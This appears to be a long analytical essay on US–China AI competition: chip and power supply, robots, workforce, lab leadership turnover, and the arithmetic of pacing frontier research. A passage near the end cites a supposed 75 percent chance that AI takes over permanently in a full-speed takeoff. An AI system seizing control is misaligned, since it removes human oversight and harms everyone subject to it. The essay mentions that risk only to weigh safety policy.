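| Power capacity added, 2025 | 543 GW | 53 GW | 10 to 1 |
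| Electricity per year | Over 10 trillion kWh (2025) | About 4.4 trillion kWh (2026 forecast) | 2.3 to 1 |
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | $4.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 1.6 to 1 |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9 to 1 |

China installed about 76 robots for every billion dollars of manufacturing output and the United States about 13, so having more factories is only part of why China installs more robots. American factories still have more robots per worker. Computer & Automation gives 307 per 10,000 manufacturing workers in the United States and 166 in China, which has far more workers.

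China also makes many of its own robots, which would matter if robots had to build more robots. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in the country in 2025, down from 57 percent in 2024. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029. At those rates, China would install between 430,000 and 520,000 robots in 2029. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses such as robotics.

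These robots still couldn't drive a production takeoff. Most industrial robots repeat a few movements in a prepared space, whereas building a chip factory involves thousands of different jobs. The robots mainly help China indirectly, by giving it experienced suppliers, factories that can make motors and sensors cheaply, and many places to test better robots.

Robots also couldn't make up for China's weaker chipmaking machines. If China can mass-produce only older chips in 2035, robots could help it make more of them, but each would do less computing than a newer chip and use more electricity per computation. China's industrial strength would therefore help it most after it had solved its lithography and memory problems.

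### China's workforce is shrinking

The United Nations' 2024 projections put China's population aged 15 to 64 at roughly 980 million in 2027, 920 million in 2035 and 800 million in 2045. The American figure stays between about 220 and 230 million. China's working-age population would therefore fall from more than four times America's to about three and a half times.

China's National Bureau of Statistics counted 7.92 million births in 2025, down from 9.54 million in 2024 and less than half the number in 2016. This drop hardly affects the workforce at any of the three arrival dates, since a child born in 2025 turns 20 in 2045. The workforce shrinks before then mostly because the large generations born in the 1960s and 1970s are reaching retirement age.

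A 6 percent fall in China's workforce between 2027 and 2035 is a small handicap compared with the growth in power capacity and robots. It may even speed up automation, since companies that can't find workers have more reason to buy robots. Xinhua reports that the International Federation of Robotics expects labour shortages to keep Chinese demand for robots high. The greater burden may be financial, because pensions and health care for several hundred million older people will compete with investment in chips and power.

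### Where AI researchers train and work

China trains more of the leading AI researchers, but the United States employs more of them. MacroPolo, a former American think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2022. Of them, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, while 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China.

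Freedom Frequency notes that American labs attract Chinese researchers with higher salaries, talented colleagues and much more compute. America's advantage in chips therefore helps its labs recruit. If China could make enough chips of its own, more of its researchers would probably stay.

American immigration policy could have the same effect sooner. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for skilled workers outside the country. A large AI lab can easily pay that for a star researcher, but a university or small start-up may not be able to, and many future leaders of the field begin there. The fee can't explain the whole decline in the number of AI scholars moving to the United States, which began years earlier.

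A loss of foreign students would take years to affect frontier AI research in the United States. Researchers already working at American labs would probably still be there in 2028, but many of the leading researchers of 2040 are now at school or university. China produces about twice as many science and engineering doctorates each year as the United States, according to the AI Futures Project. If fewer of those graduates moved to the United States, a late arrival would favour China more than the present distribution of researchers suggests.

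### Does population matter once AI does the work?

Population matters much less for research once AI can do it, because a country can then add researchers by running more copies of a model. The number of copies it can run depends on its chips and electricity. OpenAI already spends about six times as much on compute as on staff, according to the AI Futures Project.

People will matter for longer in construction and manufacturing. The world had about five million industrial robots in 2025, and China has nearly a billion people of working age. At the start of a production takeoff, AI could design factories and direct the work, but electricians, welders and machine operators would still do much of it. China has more of these workers than the United States, and a shortage of skilled labour is one reason transformers take so long to reach American buyers.

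Population could therefore help China most if AI learned to do research several years before robots learned to do manual work. If the two happened at the same time, a shrinking workforce would not be much of a weakness. Once robots could build other robots, even a small country with enough energy and materials could have a large robot workforce.

After that, a large population would still provide customers, whose use of AI brings in money and data, and soldiers for as long as armies need them. It would also have to be fed, housed and kept content, which could be difficult for a government whose citizens had lost their jobs to AI.

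### Expectations of Chinese growth have fallen

In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put China's output that year at $19.4 trillion at market exchange rates, compared with $30.6 trillion for the United States. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower Chinese prices, China's economy was about a third larger than America's, at $41 trillion. Market exchange rates better measure how many foreign chips and machines a country can afford, while purchasing power is more relevant to power stations and factories that China builds with its own workers and materials.

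The IMF expected Chinese growth to slow from 4.8 percent in 2025 to about 3.5 percent in 2030, and American growth to be a little under 2 percent. If both countries kept growing at their 2030 rates, and exchange rates and relative prices stayed the same, China's economy would overtake that of the United States at market prices around 2053, well after the latest of the three arrival dates.

In December 2020, the Centre for Economics and Business Research, a British consultancy, predicted that China's economy would overtake America's in 2028. Instead, China's output fell relative to America's, from about three quarters in 2021 to less than two thirds in 2025, because China's growth slowed, its prices barely rose and the dollar strengthened.

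The collapse of China's property market, which continued in 2026, is a large part of the slowdown. Yicai lists official figures showing that property investment fell 21.6 percent in the first ten months of the year and sales of new homes fell 13.7 percent. Wang describes a weak economy with high unemployment, in which exports are almost the only part doing well. When he wrote in November, China's main share index had fallen 12 percent since January, while the American market had risen about 10 percent.

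The same slowdown could affect the electricity boom. Clean-energy industries produced more than half of China's economic growth in 2025 and over 90 percent of the growth in investment, according to analysis described in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). China relies on building solar panels, batteries and power lines for growth as well as for energy. If grids can't absorb much more solar power, construction could slow, which would also weaken the economy that has to fund chip factories.

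### How long can American companies outspend China?

Private AI investment in the United States is 23 times that in China, before counting Chinese state funds. This lead is far larger than the American lead in economic output. The biggest American technology companies will spend around 2 percent of the country's economic output on data centres in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

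That spending can't grow at its present rate for long unless revenue from AI covers it. Suppose American companies double the compute they buy each year, a dollar buys 40 percent more compute each year, and the economy grows by 5 percent a year including inflation. Spending on data centres would then reach about 7 percent of output in 2030 and over 30 percent in 2035. Very profitable AI might pay for the 2030 spending, but could hardly pay for the 2035 spending unless it had already transformed the economy.

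China has more room to increase AI spending because it starts from a much lower level. Alibaba's plan to spend $53 billion over three years amounts to less than 0.1 percent of Chinese output a year. If advanced AI had still not arrived by 2035, American investors might well have lost patience, while Beijing could keep funding chips as industrial policy. It has put more than $150 billion into the AI supply chain since 2014 and announced up to $47.5 billion more in 2024.

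But China's low spending is also a sign of weakness, since its companies earn less from AI and can't buy enough good chips. Wang notes that the United States has a dozen companies worth more than a trillion dollars and China has none, partly because Beijing's treatment of entrepreneurs such as Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, has discouraged others. The state can fund factories, but it may be worse at identifying which new ideas work.

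### How the advantages weigh against each other

Chip supply is likely to determine who leads until at least the early 2030s. China could double its power capacity and still run no more AI, because it would lack the chips to use the extra power. America's weaknesses in electricity matter sooner than China's strengths, because a power shortage would leave American chips idle. Electricity could therefore narrow the American lead before it put China ahead.

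If China learns to mass-produce good chips in the mid-2030s, the balance shifts in its favour, because it could power new data centres faster than America, make more of their equipment at home and build more factories to supply them. Ageing and slower growth would reduce this advantage, but probably not eliminate most of it. China's workforce falls by less than 1 percent a year before 2035, and its economy still grows faster than America's.

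Slower growth weakens the older case for China, which assumed that it would eventually become rich enough to outspend everyone else. On the IMF's figures, China would still have the smaller economy at market prices in 2045. Any advantage it had then would have to come from directing more of its resources to industry and construction, and from no longer being cut off from good chips. MacAskill's even odds for 2045 are reasonable if China can get good chips by then, but too generous to China if it can't.

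### What the Gulf states, India and Europe could gain

More time would help the Gulf states attract data centres, but a shortage of electricity would limit how many they could host. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their model, a data centre in the UAE is worth 3.5 percent more than one in the United States. Yet all the Gulf countries combined generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023. AI data centres worldwide are likely to need more than 100 GW by 2030, and running 100 GW continuously would use nearly 900 terawatt-hours a year.

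War is another risk. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026 and damaged one in Bahrain. If a long war delayed projects by a year and raised construction and insurance costs, the UAE would fall from first to sixth place in the Carnegie model. Its data centres also depend on American chips, so hosting them gives the Gulf states income and bargaining power but little chance of leading without Washington's consent. A late takeoff based on chip production could give them more influence, because they have energy and money to invest in new industries.

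India has more to gain from a delay because it is growing from a low base. It generated about 1,900 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and has a large, young workforce. According to the International Federation of Robotics, India installed almost 10,500 industrial robots in 2025, and annual installations had grown by an average of 27 percent a year since 2020. If that growth continued, India would install about 115,000 robots in 2035, a third of the number China now installs each year.

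Slow construction is India's main obstacle. The American company Colt bought land in Mumbai for a 100-megawatt data centre and took six years to start running it. If typical Indian projects took a year less, India would rise from fifth to second in the Carnegie ranking. India could then become an important host for AI by 2035, though it would need its own leading lab or chip industry to compete for first place.

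Europe is strong in chip technology, with ASML and Zeiss, and the European Union accounts for about 16 percent of world manufacturing. But it has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and by mid-2026 construction had not begun on the large AI data centres the European Commission had planned more than a year earlier. New robot installations in the European Union fell by 11 percent in 2025, according to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

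A later arrival could therefore help or hurt Europe. Ten more years would let it build power lines and data centres, and an AI takeoff that relied on better chips would make ASML's knowledge more valuable. But the delay would also give China a chance to develop its own lithography machines. Europe would have the most influence if advanced AI arrived after Europe had built more compute but before China could do without ASML, which may be a short period in the 2030s.

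## Which companies would lead at an earlier or a later date?

If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, Anthropic or OpenAI will probably build it, and Google is the most likely alternative. By 2035, a richer company or a start-up that doesn't exist yet could have overtaken them. By 2045, the leader may be a government project. Companies' positions are less stable than countries' because ideas and researchers move easily between labs, and because a company can run out of money.

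### How often first place has changed

Only three companies have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index since March 2023. The release dates and scores that Epoch AI publishes give these periods in first place up to June 2026:

| Company | Took first place | Lost it | Weeks in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | February 2024 | 50 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | April 2024 | 6 |
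| OpenAI | April 2024 | June 2024 | 10 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | September 2024 | 12 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | March 2025 | 29 |
| Google | March 2025 | April 2025 | 2 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | November 2025 | 31 |
| Google | November 2025 | December 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | June 2026 | 26 |

The median period in the lead was 12 weeks. OpenAI's periods averaged 29 weeks and its rivals' averaged six, so OpenAI led 86 percent of the time. On about two thirds of days, the company in the lead was also leading exactly a year later, and that company was always OpenAI.

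Other counts differ because they measure something else. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes in the leading model since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. That count includes changes where one OpenAI model replaces another. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes in the leading company from March 2023 to November 2026.

Some of these changes may not be real. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026, it scored 162.5 and OpenAI's best model scored 161.7, a difference much smaller than the margin of error. Anthropic may also have been ahead since April, when it announced Mythos Preview. Epoch's list leaves out that model, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners.

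Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021, so it has no scores for 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3. DeepMind held the record for five days in December 2021 before its sister company Google took it. Microsoft and Nvidia followed in January 2022, then OpenAI took the lead in March and kept it for almost two years. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

First place among Chinese companies changes much more often than first place overall. Between July 2025 and July 2026, it moved between DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai ten times, while the overall record moved from one company to another three times. So if China led in 2035, today's rankings would be of little use in predicting which Chinese company was in front.

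OpenAI regained the overall record with GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat it by five points in November 2026. That lead equals about four months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. At the end of November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

### Compute by company

IFP projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have about 1.8 million B300-equivalents at the end of 2026. It projects about 350,000 for Seed, ByteDance's research team, and about 35,000 for DeepSeek. These projections are rough, but the order would stay the same even if they were far off. If OpenAI had half as much as projected and Seed had twice as much, OpenAI would still have more, at 900,000 to Seed's 700,000.

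OpenAI and Anthropic together seem to have a little over a third of the world's AI compute. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips made in 2026 are about 70 percent of all those in use. American chip designers' output of 6.89 million B300-equivalents that year then implies a world total of about 10 million, of which the two companies have about 18 percent each. That share is within the range the AI Futures Project predicted for the leading company.

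Fast growth also makes a lead in compute easy to lose. If total compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the chips in use today will provide only 9 percent of it after two years and 3 percent after three. A company that stopped buying chips for two years would no longer be able to compete for the lead, and one that started late could catch up if it had enough money.

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to be getting half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and he expects new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. But whoever gets the other half will have equally efficient chips, so the two companies could reach a majority only if their share of new capacity rose well above half in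 2028.

Among the richest companies, compute has been a poor predictor of which one leads. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, yet Google held the record for only 39 days in over three years. This is partly because Google uses many of its chips for other things. But in August 2026, the best models from xAI and Meta also scored lower than Kimi K3 from Moonshot, a much poorer company. A company seems to need a lot of compute to lead, but beyond that, its choice of research matters more.

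### Revenue and the risk of a crash

Better models bring the leading labs more revenue, which they spend on compute to build the next ones. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. Anthropic's revenue grew from a yearly rate of $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and reportedly reached $65 billion by July 2026. OpenAI's revenue tripled to over $40 billion in the year to August. Together they earned more than half of all generative AI revenue.

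Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue despite starting far behind, so the loop does not protect whoever is ahead. But it makes it harder for a poorer company to join these two. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

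In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong doubts that better models will keep earning this much. He cites a fall in the top model's lead on Epoch's index from 26 to 6 percent and suggests that models are becoming a commodity. Percentages on that index mean little, but customers could well switch if several labs offered models of similar quality. But so far, most of the money has gone to two companies.

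Both companies have also promised to spend far more than they earn. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic has signed about $800 billion in chip contracts. Parekh put OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion in September. How heavy these are depends on how fast revenue grows:

| Growth of Anthropic's revenue from July 2026 | Time needed to earn $800 billion |
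|---|---|
| Triples every year | 2.4 years |
| 30 percent a year | 5.5 years |
| None | 12 years |

Anthropic could not spend all of its revenue on these contracts, so the real times would be longer. If growth slowed sharply, the company would need money from investors or would have to renegotiate the contracts.

A crash would probably hurt Anthropic's research more than its existing business. Its compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and it estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to research and development. Anthropic could therefore keep selling Claude while cutting the work that produces better models, but it would then lose first place within months if its rivals continued their own research.

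Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are better protected from a funding crisis because they have large profits from other businesses. They planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, not much less than Anthropic has promised to spend over several years. Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it pays less towards Nvidia's profit margin. It supplies these chips to customers including Anthropic, and in a crisis it could give its own researchers the chips that rivals could no longer afford.

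### When a lab's own models speed up its research

According to Globaia, Anthropic rated 378 kinds of task involved in making its models and found that Claude led 1 percent of the work in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. People led the rest or worked alongside Claude on it, and none of the work was fully automated.

METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

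This helps Anthropic keep its lead only if its rivals gain less from their own models. If Anthropic's research went twice as fast as before and OpenAI's 1.5 times as fast, OpenAI would need a year to make the progress Anthropic makes in nine months, and Anthropic's lead would grow by three months. If both doubled their pace, OpenAI would stay the same number of months behind. METR's figure covers only one lab, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic is gaining more than its rivals.

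The effect would be larger once AI could do the research alone, because a lab that reached that point a few months early could use those months to extend its lead. The median period in first place has been 12 weeks, so delaying that point by one quarter could change which American company leads without changing which country leads.

### How ideas reach competitors

The AI Futures Project thinks all the large labs are within about a year of each other because they constantly learn each other's methods. Researchers read rivals' papers and test their models. Companies hire competitors' best staff at higher salaries and ask them how things were done.

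The spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, shows how fast this can happen. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024 and gained almost seven points on Epoch's index, the largest jump in the period covered by the table. Four months later, DeepSeek had a better one. By the end of February 2025, Google and Anthropic had their own. OpenAI still kept first place until the end of March because it had improved its method in the meantime.

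Distillation and efficient training help followers too. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, but analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) thought distillation explained only part of the companies' progress. DeepSeek has about a fiftieth of OpenAI's compute, and its best model in August matched a score that OpenAI had reached eight months earlier.

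Copying helps a company stay close to the leader much more than it helps it take the lead. All three companies that have led since 2023 had large budgets and did original research. To take the lead, a follower would have to find something its rivals had missed, or the leader would have to slow down, for example by choosing a poor method, losing funding or pausing its work.

### How long a newcomer needs

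Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it first took the record three years later. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and its Grok 4 was about three months behind the frontier two years later. Other former OpenAI employees started Thinking Machines in early 2025, and it was nine months behind by July 2026. These are among the most successful start-ups, so most newcomers would take longer or never get close.

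Staying close to the frontier has become harder for companies with less money. The French company Mistral was three or four months behind in July 2024, but 16 months behind in April 2026. Having more money doesn't guarantee keeping up, though, since Meta fell from about two months behind to eight over roughly the same period.

A company founded at the end of 2026 is very unlikely to lead by the end of 2027, but by 2035 it would have had nine years, three times as long as Anthropic needed. China may be a good place for such a company to appear, since Gul points out that hardly anyone had heard of the Chinese company DeepSeek before its models caused American technology shares to lose $1 trillion in value in early 2025.

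### What happened to leaders in older industries

Research on other fast-changing industries suggests that leaders are most vulnerable when the kind of product changes. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), studied the machines that align patterns on chips, which were forerunners of ASML's machines. Between the 1960s and the 1980s there were five generations of these machines, each led by a different company. The old leaders usually invested in the new generation, but they designed it too much like the machines they already knew.

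In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen described a related pattern in disk drives. Established companies kept their lead when a new technology improved drives for their existing customers, even if it was difficult to develop. They often lost to newcomers when drives became smaller, because the first small drives held too little data for those customers. Critics have disputed how many other industries fit his theory.

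Reasoning models were the kind of change that favours established companies, because OpenAI invented them and they served OpenAI's existing customers better. Cheap open-weight models look more like the small disk drives, since they are weaker than the best closed models but good enough for many users who care about price. If they improved faster than customers' needs grew, the companies selling expensive models could lose the revenue that funds their research.

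There are two reasons to expect AI leaders to last longer than disk drive makers did. Starting a drive company took far less money than the tens of billions of dollars a leading lab now spends on compute each year. A strong AI model can also help design its successor, which a disk drive couldn't do. These older cases took years or decades, so they are more useful for thinking about 2035 and 2045 than about 2027.

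### The chance that today's leaders stay in front

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can keep exchanging first place for years without any outsider joining them. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that an outsider takes the lead from all three and keeps it. The chance that one of the three still leads then falls as follows:

| Yearly chance that an outsider takes over | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
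|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 63 percent | 38 percent |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 39 percent | 14 percent |
| 20 percent | 80 percent | 13 percent | 1 percent |

No outsider has taken the record since March 2022, but that is weak evidence for the lowest rate. Even if the chance of an outsider taking it were 20 percent a year, the chance of none doing so in that time would be about one in three.

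The first row is consistent with MacAskill's estimates of a 95, 80 and 50 percent chance of an American win at the three dates. It would leave a 17 percent chance in 2035, and a 12 percent chance in 2045, that the winner is another American company or an American government project. At the higher rates, an American leader in 2035 would more likely be an outsider than one of today's three.

### If advanced AI arrives by 2027

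Anthropic and OpenAI have the best models and probably enough compute to build advanced AI. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's six forecasters said they expected that in 2027 an AI would be able to do all the coding at an AI company and have research judgement as good as that of the company's best people. Arrival in 2027 would leave almost no time for a newcomer to grow or for a government to build its own project.

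Anthropic is slightly ahead in December 2026, but a single release has often erased a lead of a few months. OpenAI's record of regaining first place is a good reason not to consider Anthropic a strong favourite. Google has the resources to win, though it has rarely led for long.

### If it arrives by 2035

Forethought thinks today's leading companies could still lead in 2035, but that other companies or a government project could plausibly have overtaken them. Taylor and MacAskill describe a possible AI winter, a period of falling investment after current methods reach their limits. They conclude shares in today's leading labs would be worth most if AI arrived early, because a later arrival leaves more time for valuations to crash.

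Google would be in the best position after a crash. It could keep funding research from its other profits, make its own chips and hire people from failing labs. Microsoft, Amazon or Meta could also buy a weakened rival for its models and staff. A new method would help start-ups more, especially if it needed little compute at first and the large companies had spent heavily on data centres designed for the old method. Even then, a start-up might sell itself to a large company to get chips.

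### If it arrives by 2045

By 2045, AI may cost more to develop than even the largest companies can afford, which would make a government project or a merger of several labs more likely. Governments will also have had almost two decades to see what AI can do for their armies and economies. A government could take over an existing lab instead of building a new one, and much of the staff and equipment would then stay the same.

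Pooling chips would have a limited effect today. If China has about a tenth of the world's compute, or 1 million B300-equivalents, a national project with two thirds of China's share would have less than twice as much compute as Seed and about a third as much as OpenAI. A merged OpenAI and Anthropic would have 3.6 million B300-equivalents and, by the rough square-root rule for research speed, would progress about 40 percent faster than either company alone. That would add about three and a half months a year to its lead over a rival that had only kept pace with the separate companies.

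Pooling would matter more in 2045 if China had as much compute as the United States by then. A Chinese project with two thirds of China's compute would have more than three times as much as an American company with a fifth of the US total. The United States could respond by merging its labs, but it would probably need to pay their shareholders and persuade their researchers to stay.

Secrecy could make a government takeover difficult. The AI Futures Project expects many researchers to quit if a government moves them to a secure military base and bans their phones. A government project would leak fewer ideas to competitors, but it could lose the researchers who produce them. Companies might therefore still lead even in 2045, with governments buying AI from them as they buy aircraft today. A war or a serious AI accident would make a government takeover more likely at any date, although if advanced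 AI arrives in 2027, the government might not have time to complete one.

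## Does slowing down alone hand the lead to a rival?

The United States could probably slow its frontier AI research for about a year without losing the lead to China. It might have longer if Chinese labs depend heavily on American models and ideas. Stopping the research entirely would use up the lead fastest, while the safety rules American legislators have proposed would barely reduce it. The United States has the most room to slow down in the next few years, before China can make or buy many more chips.

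In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of AI progress. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He hoped this would give researchers an extra year or two to work on keeping AI under control before it reached critical capabilities. Opponents replied that China would use the time to overtake.

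### Four ways to slow down

A full stop would ban companies from making any improvements to their frontier models, including models they use only internally. Pacing, as Parrack defines it, means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Safety rules, such as compulsory testing, slow a company only by adding costs and delays. In a joint slowdown, the rival also slows down.

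The same arithmetic applies to all four. Let L be the number of months the rival would need, at its normal speed, to reach the leader's present position. If f is the leader's speed and r the rival's, and normal speed is 1, the lead runs out after

L / (r − f)

months. For a lead of eight months, this gives:

| Policy | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Lead runs out after | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
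| Full stop | 0 | 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| Pacing | 0.5 | 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Pacing, and the rival slows somewhat | 0.5 | 0.75 | 32 months | 16 months |
| Safety rules that cost 1 percent of speed | 0.99 | 1 | 800 months | 8 months |
| Joint slowdown | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never | No limit |

The last column shows how much later the leader reaches its final capability than it would have at full speed. Against a rival at full speed, an eight-month lead allows eight months of delay, whether the leader stops or only slows down. Slowing down gradually still has an advantage, because the leader can watch the rival and speed up again before the lead is gone. Six months at half speed would use up only three months of the lead.

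The table assumes that both sides would otherwise advance equally fast. That is roughly what happened between 2023 and 2025, when the gap between American and Chinese models fluctuated around seven months.

### Would Chinese labs slow down too?

Chinese labs would probably slow down somewhat if American labs did, because part of their progress comes from following American labs. Larks (2024), in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, reproduces an argument by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern that China was not racing to build AGI. Gwern thought China's leaders were confident that they could catch up a few years after an American breakthrough and then produce the technology more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD did after Tesla. An American AGI would show other countries that AGI was possible and give them something to imitate or steal. Gwern therefore expected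 the United States to be the only country with AGI for a year, or two at most.

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs that rely on this strategy would have weaker models to distil, fewer new ideas to copy and less evidence about which expensive methods work. *America First*, an essay written days after the open letter, suggests that the United States might therefore be able to slow AI worldwide without a treaty. Its author admits that this is speculation, since nobody has measured how much of a typical Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

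The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) roughly estimates the American lead at four to eight months. But it also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because so much Chinese progress depends on American models and algorithms.

This estimate implies a degree of dependence. Suppose a share s of the rival's normal speed comes from following the leader, and this part slows down in proportion when the leader does:

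r = (1 − s) + s × f

If the leader stops, its lead lasts L / (1 − s) months. For the lead to last a year, s must be between two thirds (for a four-month lead) and one third (for an eight-month lead). In the table's 32-month case, s is one half.

Parrack's figures give a similar answer. If 3.5 times the compute makes a leading American lab's research 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese lab working only on its own ideas would move at 53 percent of the American speed. If this was also true between 2023 and 2025, when the gap hardly changed, the other 47 percent must have come from something else, most likely following the American labs. The compute ratio changed over those years, so the close agreement is partly luck.

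Chinese labs might slow down less than this, partly because they could still use existing American models and papers. A lab eight months behind would have eight months of proven methods to copy, so it might not slow down until it had almost caught up. In that case, the United States would lose its lead quickly if it halted, but China would take longer to build a lead of its own.

Chinese labs also have their own ideas. *America First* notes that they pioneered several model-design techniques that American labs now use. Gwern may also have underestimated China's ambition. The physicist Steve Hsu, whose account Gwern was interpreting, replied that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, including AGI. If so, they would presumably keep going after the Americans slowed down.

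American policy is also making Chinese labs less dependent. If the November anti-distillation measures that Parekh describes succeed, American pacing will slow Chinese labs less, but they will be further behind when it starts. In an invented example, the United States could stop for 16 months with either a lead of eight months and a dependence of one half, or a lead of 12 months and a dependence of one quarter.

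### How much speed could American labs give up?

Parrack argues that the United States can slow AI development without falling behind because its lasting advantage is its compute rather than a few months' lead in research. A lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute could match the rival's research speed using 29 percent of its own compute, and use the other 71 percent to serve customers, do safety research and improve security.

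He also suggests spending twice as much on research as China does. A single lab would need 57 percent of its compute to do this, and by the same rule its research would be about 1.4 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's. Its lead would then grow each year by about five months of work at the rival's pace.

These results compare only each side's own research and leave out the help that followers get. Between 2023 and 2025, the leader's full compute advantage only kept the gap roughly constant. If a Chinese lab gets 47 percent of its speed from following an American lab, and the American lab cuts its research compute to 29 percent, the American lab slows to 0.53 of its normal speed and the Chinese lab to 0.78. The American lab then loses three months of its lead each year, so an eight-month lead lasts 32 months. Pacing therefore probably does shorten the lead, although Parrack's calculation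 suggests otherwise, but slowly enough that the leader could continue for a year or two.

A slower pace could also protect the lead from theft. Parrack points out that if China can steal the finished models or the methods behind them, it can erase much of the American lead overnight. He cites a 2024 RAND report that found leading labs were not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that if labs slow their research while improving security as fast as they can, the United States could have a larger lead when AI becomes superhuman than if it had raced.

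This argument is strongest if theft is likely and labs would actually use the time to improve security. A slowdown alone doesn't protect anything.

### What pacing rules would do to the lead

The AI Futures Project proposes several ways for the US government to set the pace of AI development. The first is a temporary halt, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. The project sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

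A second option would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, most of which they would have to publish. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. The project assumes the safety research would also improve capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent of compute to them would.

Under the rule, OpenAI could use the equivalent of 180,000 B300s to improve its models, out of a projected 1.8 million. ByteDance's Seed team would have about the same if it used half of its 350,000 chips for research. The rule would remove most of OpenAI's advantage in research compute, but it wouldn't put OpenAI far behind any single Chinese lab.

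A third option would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. By most recent estimates, Chinese models are six to nine months behind American ones, so American researchers would work with AI about as good as the newest Chinese models. They would still have more chips, but they would no longer have better AI assistants. This rule would have little effect while AI adds little to research speed, but a large effect once AI does most of the research.

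The project would eventually prefer a limit on risk, with independent assessors estimating the danger from each company's work. It supposes, for illustration, that AI would have a 75 percent chance of taking over permanently in a full-speed takeoff, and that careful regulation could cut this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The numbers are guesses, but a reduction that large is why people who want America to win might still be willing to give up part of its lead.

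It is hard to decide when to start slowing down because each month of lead can be used only once. Members of the project give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for AI that fully automates software engineering. If the United States had an eight-month lead and slowed to half speed at the end of 2026 while China kept its normal pace, the lead would be gone by spring 2028. Slowing down then could be the right timing if such AI arrives in 2027, but would be too early if it arrives in 2030. The project's members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, though all favour trying it on a moderate scale.

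### What if China pools its compute or gets more chips?

Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail. China could pool its compute while the United States doesn't, export controls could stop working, or the United States could lose its lead by accident.

China pooling its compute would be a manageable problem at the end of 2026. If China put two thirds of its compute into a national project like the one the AI Futures Project imagined, OpenAI could match the project's research speed with about 37 percent of its own compute, compared with 29 percent in Parrack's example.

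A very strict limit on research would make pooling more dangerous. Under the limit that leaves OpenAI the equivalent of 180,000 chips, a Chinese national project that used half of its chips for research would have about 330,000. By the square-root rule, OpenAI would then work at about three quarters of the project's speed. An eight-month lead would last between two and three years, so the United States would have time to notice and relax the limit.

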